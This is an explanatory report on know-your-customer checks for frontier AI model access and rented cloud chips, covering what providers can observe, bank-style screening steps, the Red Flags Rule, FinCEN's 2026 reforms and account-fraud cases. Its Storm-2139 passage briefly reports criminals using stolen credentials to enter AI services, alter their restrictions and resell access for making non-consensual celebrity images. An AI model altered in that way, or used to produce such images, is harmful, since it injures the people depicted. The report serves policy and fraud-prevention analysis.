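# Know-Your-Customer and Customer Screening Duties for Frontier AI Models and Cloud Computing

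## Who sells access to AI models and computing power, and what they can check

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a seller takes to learn who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Banks have used them for decades to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. In 2023 Microsoft and several researchers proposed extending these checks to artificial intelligence, where two kinds of service raise similar concerns about who the customer is. One is access to a frontier model, which is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. The other is the rental of the specialised chips that developers need to train and run such models. The concerns are partly military. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that US export controls kept certain chips out of China but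 did not stop Chinese customers from using the same chips over the internet. The concerns are also about public safety, since a capable model might help a malicious customer with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

### The chain from chip to user

Several firms usually stand between a chip and the person who benefits from it. For example, a lawyer might type a question into a contract-checking app. The app's maker is the customer of a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and it may buy access through a reseller. The developer runs its model on chips in a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The cloud provider may lease some of its chips from another owner. Each firm sees a different part of the transaction.

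*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Department of Commerce, compares selling chips outright with infrastructure as a service, the renting of processors, storage and networks over the internet. A seller knows the first buyer of a chip but cannot track the chip to a second owner, see what it computes or switch it off. An owner that keeps the chip and rents out time on it can refuse a customer, measure how much computing the customer uses and end access at any time. If the owner leases the chip to a cloud provider, however, it does not know who uses the chip through that provider.

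For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) reviewed cloud providers' privacy policies and spoke to people in the industry. They found that providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, card details, network addresses and device identifiers. Providers also record the type of hardware a customer orders and the hours it runs, and they measure power consumption and traffic between machines for maintenance. They do not normally look at the customer's code or data, and they design their systems so that they cannot.

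A model developer receives the request itself. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS and found that all four meter each request in tokens (the fragments of text used to measure and bill usage) and tie requests to an authenticated account. The paper calls this account identity and "not full regulatory KYC". The developer knows which account sent the request and who pays for it, but that doesn't establish who controls the company behind the account.

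When a request comes through a reseller, the developer sees the reseller's account and network address rather than the customer's. Customers may also not know which model they are getting. *KBF* (2026), a test of relay and reseller services, compared 28 unofficial access points with the models they claimed to offer and found 7 whose answers did not match.

The lawyer at the end of the chain is the hardest person for the developer to identify. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that business customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stays the same for each end user. Firms in the middle can forward the code, as Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes for a service that routes requests to several developers. The code lets OpenAI block one abusive user without blocking the app's other users, but it does not give OpenAI the user's name. OpenAI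 relies on the app's maker to stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

| Party | Identity and payment | Network address | Amount of computing | Content of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of chips | First buyer only | None | Number of chips sold | None |
| Cloud provider renting out chips | Account holder and billing details | Customer's | Chip-hours, power use, internal traffic | Normally none |
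| Developer selling model access directly | Account holder and billing details | Sender's, which may be an intermediary's | Tokens per request | Prompts and answers, with exceptions for approved customers |
| Cloud provider selling a developer's model | Account holder and billing details | Sender's, which may be an intermediary's | Tokens per request | Kept for some models and not for others |
| Reseller or app maker | Whatever it collects from its own users | End user's | Its own users' requests | Passes through its systems |

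### What model access reveals and what rented chips reveal

By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses from business customers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. This lets it read what a customer asked for, which no cloud provider renting out bare chips can do. OpenAI does not keep prompts for staff to read from customers it approves for "zero data retention", which tend to be large organisations with sensitive data. These customers take on responsibility for their own users' conduct. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that would automatically look for patterns across such a customer's requests and give staff only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's reason for building it was that some serious misuse becomes visible only over many interactions, or when several accounts work together.

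Anthropic started from the same observation but set a stricter default. Its *Covered Models* policy requires that prompts and answers for its Fable and Mythos models be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that sells the models. As an exception, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models for internal business use while it prepares an alternative.

Who holds those files depends on where the customer buys access to the model. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, buyers on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS marketplace for models, had to agree to send their prompts to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS's *Data retention* page now states that AWS keeps the prompts for up to 30 days, may review them itself and does not pass them to the developer. AWS also copies each model into accounts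 that the developer cannot enter, according to its *Data protection* page. If a customer instead buys through Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product, Anthropic holds the retained data. It would therefore be a mistake to write a monitoring duty for "the developer" on the assumption that the developer always has the evidence, because on Bedrock AWS holds it.

A firm that rents out chips relies mainly on records of how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and what it was billed. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating the work done from these records. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed and by the rental time gives the most computing the customer could have performed. A customer with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, could perform at most about 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. That exceeds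 the 10<sup>25</sup> training operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The figure is only an upper limit, because chips rarely run at full speed and the customer may have split the total among many small jobs.

It is harder for a provider to tell what kind of job a customer is running. Training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate with little outside traffic, while serving a model to users produces a different pattern. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software used only technical measurements to distinguish AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They doubt that the result would hold in a commercial data centre, where hardware and software vary far more, and add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer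 can also disguise a job, though this makes it run somewhat slower.

Cloud providers have better evidence of how much computing a customer used than of who the customer is. Customers can falsify much of the identity information a provider holds, but they can hardly alter the record of hardware and hours used to calculate their bill.

The two services also differ in scale. Few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so a provider could spend days of staff time on each. Model access involves a very large number of small requests, many of them sent by other software. Ansari observes that nobody has yet worked out in practice how checks designed for large compute customers would transfer to model access. Not every proposal covers both services. Heim and colleagues exclude firms that sell only ready-made model access from their definition of a compute provider.

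### The steps of customer screening

A screening programme is a firm's written set of policies for identifying, assessing, monitoring and refusing customers. Egan and Heim adapted the steps banks usually follow to large rentals of computing power. The same steps can be used for model access, although a developer would be unlikely to apply all of them to someone with a small monthly subscription.

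The firm first collects details about the customer, which are unverified at this stage. For a company, these include its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. For the people behind it, they include names, dates of birth, nationalities and identity documents.

The provider then verifies these details, for instance against government registers. US rules call the two steps together a customer identification programme. A successful check shows that the company exists and that its details match the register, but not that the person who opened the account is authorised to act for the company, or that the same person will still be using the account next month.

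The third step is to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if someone else signs for it. Egan and Heim use the definition from the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. This step can connect an unfamiliar name to a known one. It is also the step that determined customers work hardest to defeat, and Egan and Heim report that the same agency has struggled with shell companies that hide illicit activity. Banks respond to higher-risk customers with "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Heim and colleagues think that cloud providers may need something similar when a well-resourced customer is hiding its identity.

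The firm then checks the names against official lists. In the United States, the main ones are the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations subject to export restrictions. A confirmed match is strong evidence, but finding no match shows only that the government has not listed that name. If the previous step identified a front instead of the real owner, the firm has searched for the wrong name.

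The firm then asks what the customer wants the service for. Egan and Heim concede that a cloud provider will find the answer hard to verify, because training a model and running one both use a great deal of computing and the provider cannot see inside the customer's workload. The provider can roughly check the answer against the types of chip ordered, how they are connected and the number of hours. A model developer that retains prompts can check more closely by comparing the stated purpose with what the customer actually asks. But a prompt about a dangerous pathogen may look much the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or from someone pretending to work in one.

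Sellers can keep checking customers after an account opens by monitoring how they use the service. A cloud provider can notice a customer whose use grows far beyond the project it described. A developer can screen requests. OpenAI began sorting requests by risk when it introduced GPT-5. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI warns it before cutting off its access to the model, usually after seven days. Monitoring can show that behaviour has changed or looks suspicious, but it cannot establish who is responsible, and a customer who divides work among several providers may look ordinary to each of them.

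Finally, the firm can refuse the customer, close the account or report it to the authorities. Closing an account is technically easy for a cloud provider, but blocking one particular model on rented chips is harder because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to know which model was running. Refusal also protects only the firm that refuses, since the customer may try a competitor the same day. Even when every earlier step has failed, investigators can use good records after an incident to trace who rented what.

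### Voluntary policy and legal duty

Companies can take all of these steps without being legally required to, and much of what developers do today rests on their own policies. For example, Anthropic set the 30-day retention rule for its Fable and Mythos models, and it decides which models the rule covers, how long the period lasts and who is exempt. A company can revise such a policy quickly, as the change on Bedrock within a few months of launch shows, but it can loosen the policy as quickly as tighten it. The policy binds the company's customers through their contracts but does not bind its competitors.

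Outsiders may also find it hard to tell how effective a voluntary promise is in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework covering Nvidia's NeMo software that lists KYC screening "for users with high output needs" among its access controls. The paper gave that framework 0% for proof that its containment measures would be sufficient, because it found little evidence that they would be.

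A legal duty to check customers applies to every firm within its scope, including those that would rather not check, and gives a regulator the power to inspect and punish. That power makes the duty effective. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored them until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Egan and Heim also found that, in 2023, US cloud providers had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before providing advanced computing power. The Commerce Department proposed such an obligation for foreign customers in 2024, and a US export rule of November 2026 concerns the ownership of customers who rent computing power.

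Lawmakers who want such a duty must decide how much of it to spell out. They can list the documents a firm must collect and the tests it must run, or they can write a method-neutral rule, which requires the firm to look for a problem but lets it choose the technique. Finance offers a model for the second approach, in which a firm adopts a written programme with its board's approval and makes its checks stricter where it judges the risk to be higher. That approach may or may not suit companies that sell model access and computing power, and the answer may depend on whether they are trying to find a fraudster with a stolen card or a state body that can afford to set up a convincing company.

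## What a risk-based, board-approved screening programme requires

The clearest American example of this kind of duty is the Red Flags Rule, which requires banks, lenders and some other businesses to look for identity theft among their customers. The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003 directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other agencies to make firms establish "reasonable policies and procedures" against identity theft, according to a Federal Register notice (2018). The agencies proposed the rule in July 2006, according to the Federal Register's *Identity Theft Red Flags and Address Discrepancies* (2007), and published the final version in November 2007.

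### Who must have a programme

The FTC's version appears in *Identity Theft Rules* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It requires a programme only from financial institutions and creditors that are under the FTC's authority and offer "covered accounts". An account is a continuing relationship through which a person obtains a product or service. Accounts mainly for personal or household use are covered if they allow repeated payments, as credit card, mobile phone and utility accounts do. Any other account, such as one for a small business, is covered if identity theft is a reasonably foreseeable risk to the customers or the firm.

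The firm therefore partly decides how far the rule applies. It must periodically carry out a risk assessment covering how customers open and access their accounts and what identity theft the firm has experienced.

The rule covers only financial institutions and creditors, so selling a monthly subscription to an AI model doesn't by itself bring a company within it, even though the subscription resembles a mobile phone account. In 2010 Congress narrowed the meaning of "creditor", mainly to firms that use credit reports, supply information to credit bureaus or lend money. A company that only charges a card each month is unlikely to qualify. The rule is still useful as a pattern that lawmakers could copy for AI and cloud companies.

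Adapting the FTC's identity theft rules to screen AI customers would require changing at least one definition. The FTC's regulations define identity theft as fraud that uses another person's identifying information without authority. This definition would not cover someone who forms a real company, names its real directors and lies about why it wants a powerful model.

### Identify, detect, respond and update

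A firm with covered accounts must write a programme designed to detect, prevent and mitigate identity theft, when someone opens an account and later. The programme must suit the firm's size, complexity and type of business. It must include reasonable policies and procedures for four tasks.

The firm begins by identifying the red flags that matter for its accounts. The rule defines a red flag as a pattern, practice or specific activity that indicates possible identity theft. Guidelines attached to the rule sort red flags into five categories:

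- warnings from credit bureaus or fraud-detection services;
- suspicious documents;
- suspicious personal details;
- unusual use of an account;
- notice from a customer, a victim, the police or someone else.

A supplement gives 26 examples, including a photograph that does not resemble the applicant, a telephone number that unusually many other applicants have given, and sudden activity on a long-unused account. A model developer could look for all three, except perhaps the photograph, which it would first have to request. Other examples would be of little use to it, such as a Social Security number that appears in the government's file of deaths, because a company that never asks for the number cannot check it.

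Every firm with covered accounts must perform the four tasks. It must also consider the guidelines, including the five categories, and adopt those that are appropriate. It "may consider" the 26 examples, so it could leave out most of them and still comply, as long as the red flags it chose were reasonable for its own accounts.

The firm must then detect the red flags it has chosen. The guidelines suggest verifying the identity of new customers, authenticating existing ones, monitoring transactions and checking changes of address. They do not specify software, an alert threshold or an acceptable number of false alarms.

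When the firm finds a red flag, it should respond in proportion to the risk. The guidelines list nine possible responses, including watching the account, contacting the customer, changing passwords, closing the account, notifying the police, and deciding that no response is warranted. The rule does not create a general duty to report incidents to the government, although banks and certain other firms must report suspicious activity under separate laws.

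Finally, the firm must update the programme periodically. The guidelines set no interval between updates, but they list reasons to update, including new methods of identity theft and detection, new types of account, and business changes such as mergers.

The same part of the regulations contains a much tighter rule for companies that issue payment cards. If an issuer receives a change of address and then, within a set period of at least 30 days, a request for another card on the same account, it may not send the card until it has checked the change. It can notify the cardholder at the old address, use another channel they agreed on earlier, or follow a method in its own identity-theft programme. Regulators have chosen the red flag and the immediate response, and the issuer has some choice only about how to check. They could be this specific because the fraud follows a familiar sequence in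 which a thief redirects someone's post and then orders a card.

### Approval, reports and contractors

The board, or a suitable committee of it, must approve the first written programme. If a creditor has no board, a designated senior manager can approve it. The board, a committee or a senior manager must then help oversee, develop and run the programme, so a board can approve the document once and delegate most of the later work.

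The guidelines call for staff to report at least once a year to whoever oversees the programme. The report should cover how effective the policies are, what significant incidents occurred, how managers responded and what ought to change. The firm must also train staff as necessary.

A firm that hires contractors must exercise "appropriate and effective oversight" of them. For instance, it could require a contractor to detect relevant red flags and either report or act on them. An AI developer under a similar duty could pay an outside company to check passports, but it would have to make sure the company had reasonable procedures.

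This provision may not cover resellers. The rule defines a service provider as someone who provides a service directly to the firm, but a reseller buys model access from the developer and sells it to its own customers. If lawmakers copied the wording unchanged, the developer might not have to oversee its reseller, though it would have to oversee a company that checks passports for it.

### The details a bank must collect

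The eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* normally requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth before opening an account, even if the bank considers the customer low-risk. Americans give a taxpayer number, while foreigners can give the number of a passport or certain other government documents.

The bank can choose how to verify a customer's details, as long as its procedures allow it to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. It can inspect documents, such as a driver's licence or a company's articles of incorporation. It can also check the details against a credit bureau or public database, contact the customer, or ask another financial institution for a reference. The bank must write down which methods it will use and when. It must also plan for customers who open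 accounts without appearing in person, which is how almost all customers of AI and cloud companies sign up.

The bank can verify a customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens, so its procedures must cover what the customer may do in the meantime, when the bank will refuse or close the account, and when it will report suspicious activity. The bank must check whether the customer appears on designated government lists of known or suspected terrorists. It must keep the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes and its verification records for five years after making them.

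The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud providers borrowed the idea of a customer identification programme from banking. A bank may rely on another financial institution's checks if doing so is reasonable and the other institution has its own anti-money-laundering duty and is supervised by a federal regulator. The other institution must also certify every year that it has implemented its anti-money-laundering programme and will perform the checks. These conditions would be hard to reproduce for a chain of AI resellers, which have no equivalent regulator.

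Banks must usually identify a company's beneficial owners as well, although they need to name only one person who controls it. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* notes that verifying that a named owner is a real person does not establish that this person owns the company. A bank may rely on what a customer says about its ownership unless the bank knows facts that cast reasonable doubt on it, so a bank can comply fully and still record the wrong owner.

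### The reform of bank programmes in 2026

The identity and ownership checks are part of a bank's wider programme against money laundering. In April 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency responsible for these programmes, proposed rewriting the rules. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) traces the basic design to a 1992 law, which named four elements: internal policies, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Congress made programmes mandatory in 2001. The Red Flags Rule does not require independent testing, so the annual report on an identity-theft programme can come entirely from the staff who run it.

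The proposal would require eleven types of financial institution, from banks to casinos, to assess their risks and give more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. FinCEN (2026) presents this as a move away from a "check-the-box" exercise.

The proposal also distinguishes establishing a programme, which means designing it with all the required elements, from maintaining it, which means carrying it out "in all material respects". Once a bank has established a sound programme, regulators could take major action under the programme rule only if the bank failed to carry it out in a significant or systemic way. Banking regulators acting on FinCEN's authority would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice first.

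This would protect banks from punishment for isolated mistakes, but it could also tempt them to produce an impressive document and do little with it. FinCEN therefore rules out "paper programs". For example, if an institution's own testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk, but it keeps treating those customers as low-risk, its programme is not reasonably designed and the protection does not apply.

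The reform was unfinished in late 2026. The public could comment until June 9. Three banking regulators issued matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the programme rules as proposals on October 26. The consultancy K2 Integrity says the final rules, if adopted as proposed, would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued them. Banks would therefore remain under the older rules until at least late 2027.

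FinCEN has dealt with ownership checks separately. Morrison Foerster reports that in August 2026 it permanently exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners to the government. In November it proposed changes to the ownership checks that banks perform. According to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026), the proposal would make permanent the relief granted in February, under which banks need not repeat the check each time an existing corporate customer opens another account. Banks would still have to check again if they learned facts that cast doubt on the earlier information. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and the existing rule still applies, with the February relief.

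### Risk-based effort, board approval and freedom of method

Lawmakers could adopt any one of these three features without the other two, and each has a different purpose.

A risk-based programme is meant to put limited staff and money where they will do the most good, so institutions need permission to do less for some customers as well as instructions to do more for others. Under FinCEN's 2024 proposal, banks would have had to consider both higher-risk and lower-risk customers, but commenters objected that examiners could still punish a bank for reducing its work on low-risk customers. FinCEN withdrew that proposal, and the 2026 version adopts wording from the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 that expressly prioritises higher-risk customers when institutions allocate resources. FinCEN also hopes that judging customers case by case will discourage banks from closing the accounts of whole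 groups.

The weakness of this approach is its reliance on the firm's assessment of risk, since a customer wrongly classed as low-risk receives the least attention. Examiners would check whether a bank's spending follows from a reasonable assessment, but FinCEN does not want them to replace the bank's judgement with their own.

A law can also require risk-based checks without letting companies choose how to carry them out. For example, it could sort AI customers into three groups by the amount of computing they buy and specify the documents each group must provide, with stricter requirements for groups that pose more risk.

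Board approval is meant to secure the support of the people who control the budget. FinCEN connects approval by senior leaders with a "culture of compliance", in which those leaders visibly support the work, provide enough resources and make sure information reaches the right people. This would matter in an AI company because screening can turn away paying customers. A compliance officer who wants to refuse a large contract has a stronger position if the board has already approved the grounds for refusal. Board approval also leaves a record of who accepted a particular weakness, such as a decision not to ask small customers for identity documents.

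Board approval gives outsiders little evidence of whether the checks work, because directors may not understand the detection methods and can approve a weak programme as easily as a strong one. Requiring approval also burdens some organisations. Credit unions told FinCEN in response to its 2024 proposal that many of their directors are volunteers, and Native American tribes objected that the duty could fall on their governing councils.

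Existing law allows some risk-based programmes to operate without a board's approval. Under FinCEN's current rules in the eCFR, a bank's board, or an equivalent body, must approve its anti-money-laundering programme. FinCEN says this requirement applies to banks without a federal supervisor, and that other banks have the same duty under their own regulators' rules. Securities brokers and insurers need approval only from senior managers. FinCEN's rules for casinos and money-transfer businesses do not specify who must approve the programme, although those businesses must match their controls to their risks. The 2026 proposal would let every type of institution choose whether its board or appropriate senior managers approve the programme, unless another law required the board's approval.

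When firms can choose their own screening methods, they can use tools that suit their size and change them when criminals change theirs. FinCEN argues that financial institutions know their customers and businesses better than the government does. A small local bank might rely on employees who have known its customers for years, while a large bank might use statistical models. FinCEN encourages firms to consider artificial intelligence and digital identity tools but requires no particular technology, partly because new tools may not suit smaller institutions. It also promises that banks will not face additional risk of major regulatory action solely because they responsibly try something new.

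This freedom makes it harder for a regulator to judge the result. FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect every illicit transaction, and its proposal would treat a programme as "effective" if the institution had established and maintained it properly. The test covers how the programme is designed and run, and sets no minimum share of criminals it must catch. A bank could pass while missing more crime than a competitor with different methods. It is not possible to tell from the rules alone whether such programmes reduce crime in practice.

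The bank identification rule shows how lawmakers can mix these features. It specifies the four details a bank must collect, ties the verification effort to risk and leaves much of the method to the bank. It has no approval requirement of its own but is part of a larger programme that has one.

### Programme duties and other ways to assign responsibility

A programme duty regulates how a firm looks for problems. Other laws prescribe an exact step, hold the firm responsible for the outcome, or base its liability on what it knew. The differences are clearest when a firm checks carefully and still admits the wrong customer.

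| Type of duty | What the law requires | When the firm breaks the law | If a prohibited customer gets past careful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening programme, as in the Red Flags Rule | A reasonable written programme that the firm follows and updates | It has no programme, has an unreasonable one or fails to follow it | Usually no breach |
| Prescribed technique, as in the hold on replacement cards | A particular step in particular circumstances | It omits the step | No breach if the firm took the step |
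| Strict liability, as in US sanctions law | No dealings with a prohibited person | The dealing takes place | Breach, though good checks can reduce the penalty |
| Knowledge standard, as in parts of US export law | No transaction that the firm knows, or has reason to know, is prohibited | It goes ahead despite that knowledge | No breach unless the firm ignored or avoided warning signs |

US sanctions law imposes strict liability, so the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose a civil penalty on an American company that unknowingly sells a service to a sanctioned person. OFAC does not generally require companies to have a compliance programme, but its 2019 framework strongly encourages one. The framework's five parts are management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training.

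The elements of a sanctions programme resemble those of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme, but a bank without an anti-money-laundering programme breaks the law even if all its customers are honest. A software company with no sanctions programme breaks sanctions law only if it deals with someone it should not have served. OFAC then considers the quality of the company's programme when deciding how to respond and how large a penalty to impose.

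Strict liability gives a company a reason to care about results, because good paperwork will not excuse a prohibited sale. This incentive is weaker if the company does not expect anyone to discover the sale. Strict liability can also lead a cautious company to refuse honest customers from an entire country or industry rather than take a small risk of a penalty.

A knowledge standard makes liability depend on what the firm knew or had reason to know. Some US export restrictions apply when an exporter knows that a product is going to a prohibited user or will be used for a prohibited purpose. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and the government can infer that awareness from evidence that the exporter deliberately avoided the facts. Otherwise, an exporter could protect itself by asking no questions. The Commerce Department publishes examples of red flags and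 tells exporters to resolve them before going ahead.

A programme duty requires a firm to search its customer records for problems that nothing has brought to its attention, which a knowledge standard alone does not. A programme duty can also include a knowledge standard. FinCEN's 2026 proposal, for example, would require an institution to update its risk assessment promptly when it "knows or has reason to know" of a significant change in its risks.

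### Two programmes for the same company

Suppose a company called Fernhill sells access to an AI model and must follow a rule with the same wording as the Red Flags Rule. It has 200,000 accounts. Of these, 170,000 are personal subscriptions with a monthly usage limit, 28,000 belong to software developers who pay for what they use, and 2,000 belong to businesses with signed contracts.

Fernhill begins with the 800 cases it confirmed last year in which someone opened or took over an account with another person's details. Of these, 200 involved personal subscriptions (about 0.1% of all such accounts), 590 involved developer accounts (about 2.1%) and 10 involved business accounts (about 0.5%). A thief can also spend far more through a developer account before the victim notices. Fernhill concludes that all three types need some protection but developer accounts need the most.

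Fernhill could respond by concentrating its checks on sign-up. About 1,500 people open developer accounts each month. Fernhill asks each for a government identity document and a live photograph before allowing them to spend more than $100 a month. A contractor compares the two and refers the uncertain cases, about 10%, to Fernhill's staff, who spend 20 minutes on each of these 150 cases, or 50 hours a month. For personal subscriptions, Fernhill checks only that the billing address matches the card. Once an account is open, staff investigate if someone changes both the password and the payment card on the same day, or if a victim complains.

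Fernhill could instead ask for no identity documents and concentrate on what happens after customers sign up. It would confirm each new customer's telephone number and reject numbers that many other applicants have used. Software would then monitor all 200,000 accounts for sudden changes in use and for devices or cards that appear on many accounts, with a lower alert threshold for developer accounts. If the software flagged 0.4% of accounts each month, staff would have to examine 800 cases, pausing further spending on each account and contacting the customer. At 15 minutes per case, this would take 200 hours a month.

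Both programmes could satisfy the wording. Each identifies red flags relevant to Fernhill's accounts, checks for them when an account is opened and afterwards, and sets out a response. In either case, the board would approve the document, managers would receive an annual report, and Fernhill would train its staff, supervise its contractors and revise the programme as the risks changed.

The programmes would catch different people and inconvenience different customers. The identity check would stop many thieves who had a stolen card but no matching document. It would do little to protect an honest developer who passed the check in January and lost control of the account in June. The monitoring software would have a better chance of noticing that takeover, but it might let the thief with the stolen card use the model for several days before detecting the fraud. The identity check would collect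 sensitive documents from about 18,000 developers a year, most of them honest, while the monitoring software would interrupt some honest customers whose workloads had suddenly grown.

An inspector could confirm that either programme was operating and that Fernhill had good reasons for it, but could not tell from the documents which one stopped more identity theft. The rule would not require Fernhill to run both and compare them.

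Fernhill's programme would fail if it copied all 26 examples from the supplement but assigned nobody to look for them. It would also fail if it checked new customers but had no procedure for existing accounts, which the rule also covers. Fernhill would have to revise the programme if circumstances changed. Suppose it began letting each developer create separate logins for 50 colleagues, and thieves started using those logins to get into accounts. Even if the original programme was reasonable when the board approved it, Fernhill could not keep treating the new logins as low-risk once it had evidence to the contrary in its own records.

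## Account fraud against AI and cloud providers

Account fraud means using someone else's account without permission, or getting or using an account by deceiving the provider about who the customer is, whether the customer will pay, or how many separate customers there are. Fraudsters often combine these methods. In most cases someone ends up with an unpaid bill, or a bill for computing they never used, which gives the provider evidence of the fraud. The provider would not have this evidence about a customer who pays on time and lies only about what the account is for.

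### False identities, payments, customer numbers and authority

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, obtained the personal data of 70 people through a dark-web forum in 2017. One of them was Marc Merrill, co-founder of the games company Riot Games. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024), Ho took control of Merrill's online credit card accounts, opened an email account in his name and got AWS and Google to supply US$5.4 million of cloud computing, which he used to mine cryptocurrency. He charged about S$7 million to Merrill's American Express card, according to The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022). The Block's *DOJ charges cryptocurrency miner for stealing $5M worth of computing power* (2019) reported that American prosecutors alleged Ho was briefly one of AWS's largest customers. Checking that Merrill existed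 would not have exposed Ho, because Merrill was real and wealthy enough that he might have rented that much computing.

Charles Parks, an American, deceived two cloud providers, mainly about payment. Between January and August 2021 he obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from them and did not pay for it, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He registered numerous accounts under various names and companies, including two that he actually ran, and persuaded the providers to raise his service levels. He told one of them that he was building an online training business for 10,000 students, but no such business existed and he was mining cryptocurrency. A court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison in 2025.

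Smaller frauds of this kind are common in the sale of model access. Some people use a stolen card, and others sign up to pay later and never do. Many then resell the access. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) describes services that sell access to frontier models at a tenth of the normal price because they got it for free. The sellers use automated systems to open many accounts, so no single account needs to yield much.

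One person can exploit free trials by posing as many customers. A company offering a free month loses little if someone signs up twice, but some people open thousands of accounts. In April 2026 GitHub (2026), which sells the coding assistant Copilot, reported "a significant rise in abuse" of its trials. It stopped new trials of the Pro plan and three days later paused existing ones, so honest users lost their trials too.

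Stripe, a payments company, has published the most figures on this problem. In *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, Bakouch reports that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies using Stripe are linked to someone opening multiple accounts. However, in an interview for Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent-native World*, Stripe put the share at about 7%. The two figures may cover different months or use different definitions. Because Stripe sells fraud-detection software, its figures are better evidence that the problem is widespread than of its exact size.

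In the remaining kind of fraud, someone uses a genuine account without permission. Software usually identifies itself to an AI service with an access key, a string of characters that works like a password, and anyone who copies the key can use the service at the owner's expense. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139, which collected custom、ers' credentials exposed in public sources. The group used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, altered what the services would do, and resold the access. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

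Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024 and sued ten unnamed people that December, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. In February 2025 it named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Stricter identity checks at sign-up would not have stopped this group, because it used the accounts of real customers who could have passed those checks.

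Thieves can also take over personal accounts. PYMNTS warned in *Gift Card Loophole Gives Hackers a New Way to Cash Out* (July 2026) that hackers could use AI accounts with stored payment details to make purchases that look legitimate.

### Signals a provider can look for

A fraudster who opens many accounts can invent a new name for each one, but finds it harder to use a new computer, network and payment card every time. Providers can therefore look for accounts that have any of these in common. Stripe's *Refund abuse* recommends matching device fingerprints (combinations of settings that help to identify a particular computer or phone), network addresses, email patterns and cards. A couple may share a device, so two accounts on one device are much weaker evidence of fraud than 300.

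These comparisons matter because an ordinary login system checks only whether a credential is valid. *AI Token Abuse*, published by Fingerprint, a company that sells device identification, points out that such a system accepts a valid account, key or card no matter who uses it or from how many machines.

Other signals come from outside the provider. A bank may decline a card, or a cardholder may dispute a charge. Card networks also send merchants early warnings of suspected fraud. Bakouch says Stripe can now predict which payments will trigger a warning, so the merchant can refund them before a dispute begins. The owner of a hijacked account may complain when the bill arrives.

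All five categories of warning sign in the Red Flags Rule have some use for AI and cloud accounts. The 26 examples in the eCFR fit less well because they were written with banks and lenders in mind.

| Category in the Red Flags Rule | What carries over to AI and cloud accounts | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from credit bureaus or fraud-detection services | Card networks' fraud warnings and payment companies' risk scores | All four examples, which rely on a credit bureau |
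| Suspicious documents | Forged or altered documents, if the provider asks for any | The whole category, if a customer needs only an email address and a card |
| Suspicious personal details | Telephone numbers or addresses that many applicants share, and details linked to earlier fraud | Checks on Social Security numbers and comparisons with credit reports |
| Unusual use of an account | A missed first payment, a sudden rise in use, or activity on a long-unused account | Returned post and missing paper statements |
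| Notice from victims, police or others | Complaints from cardholders and from owners of hijacked accounts | Complaints about accounts in invented names, which have no victim to make them |

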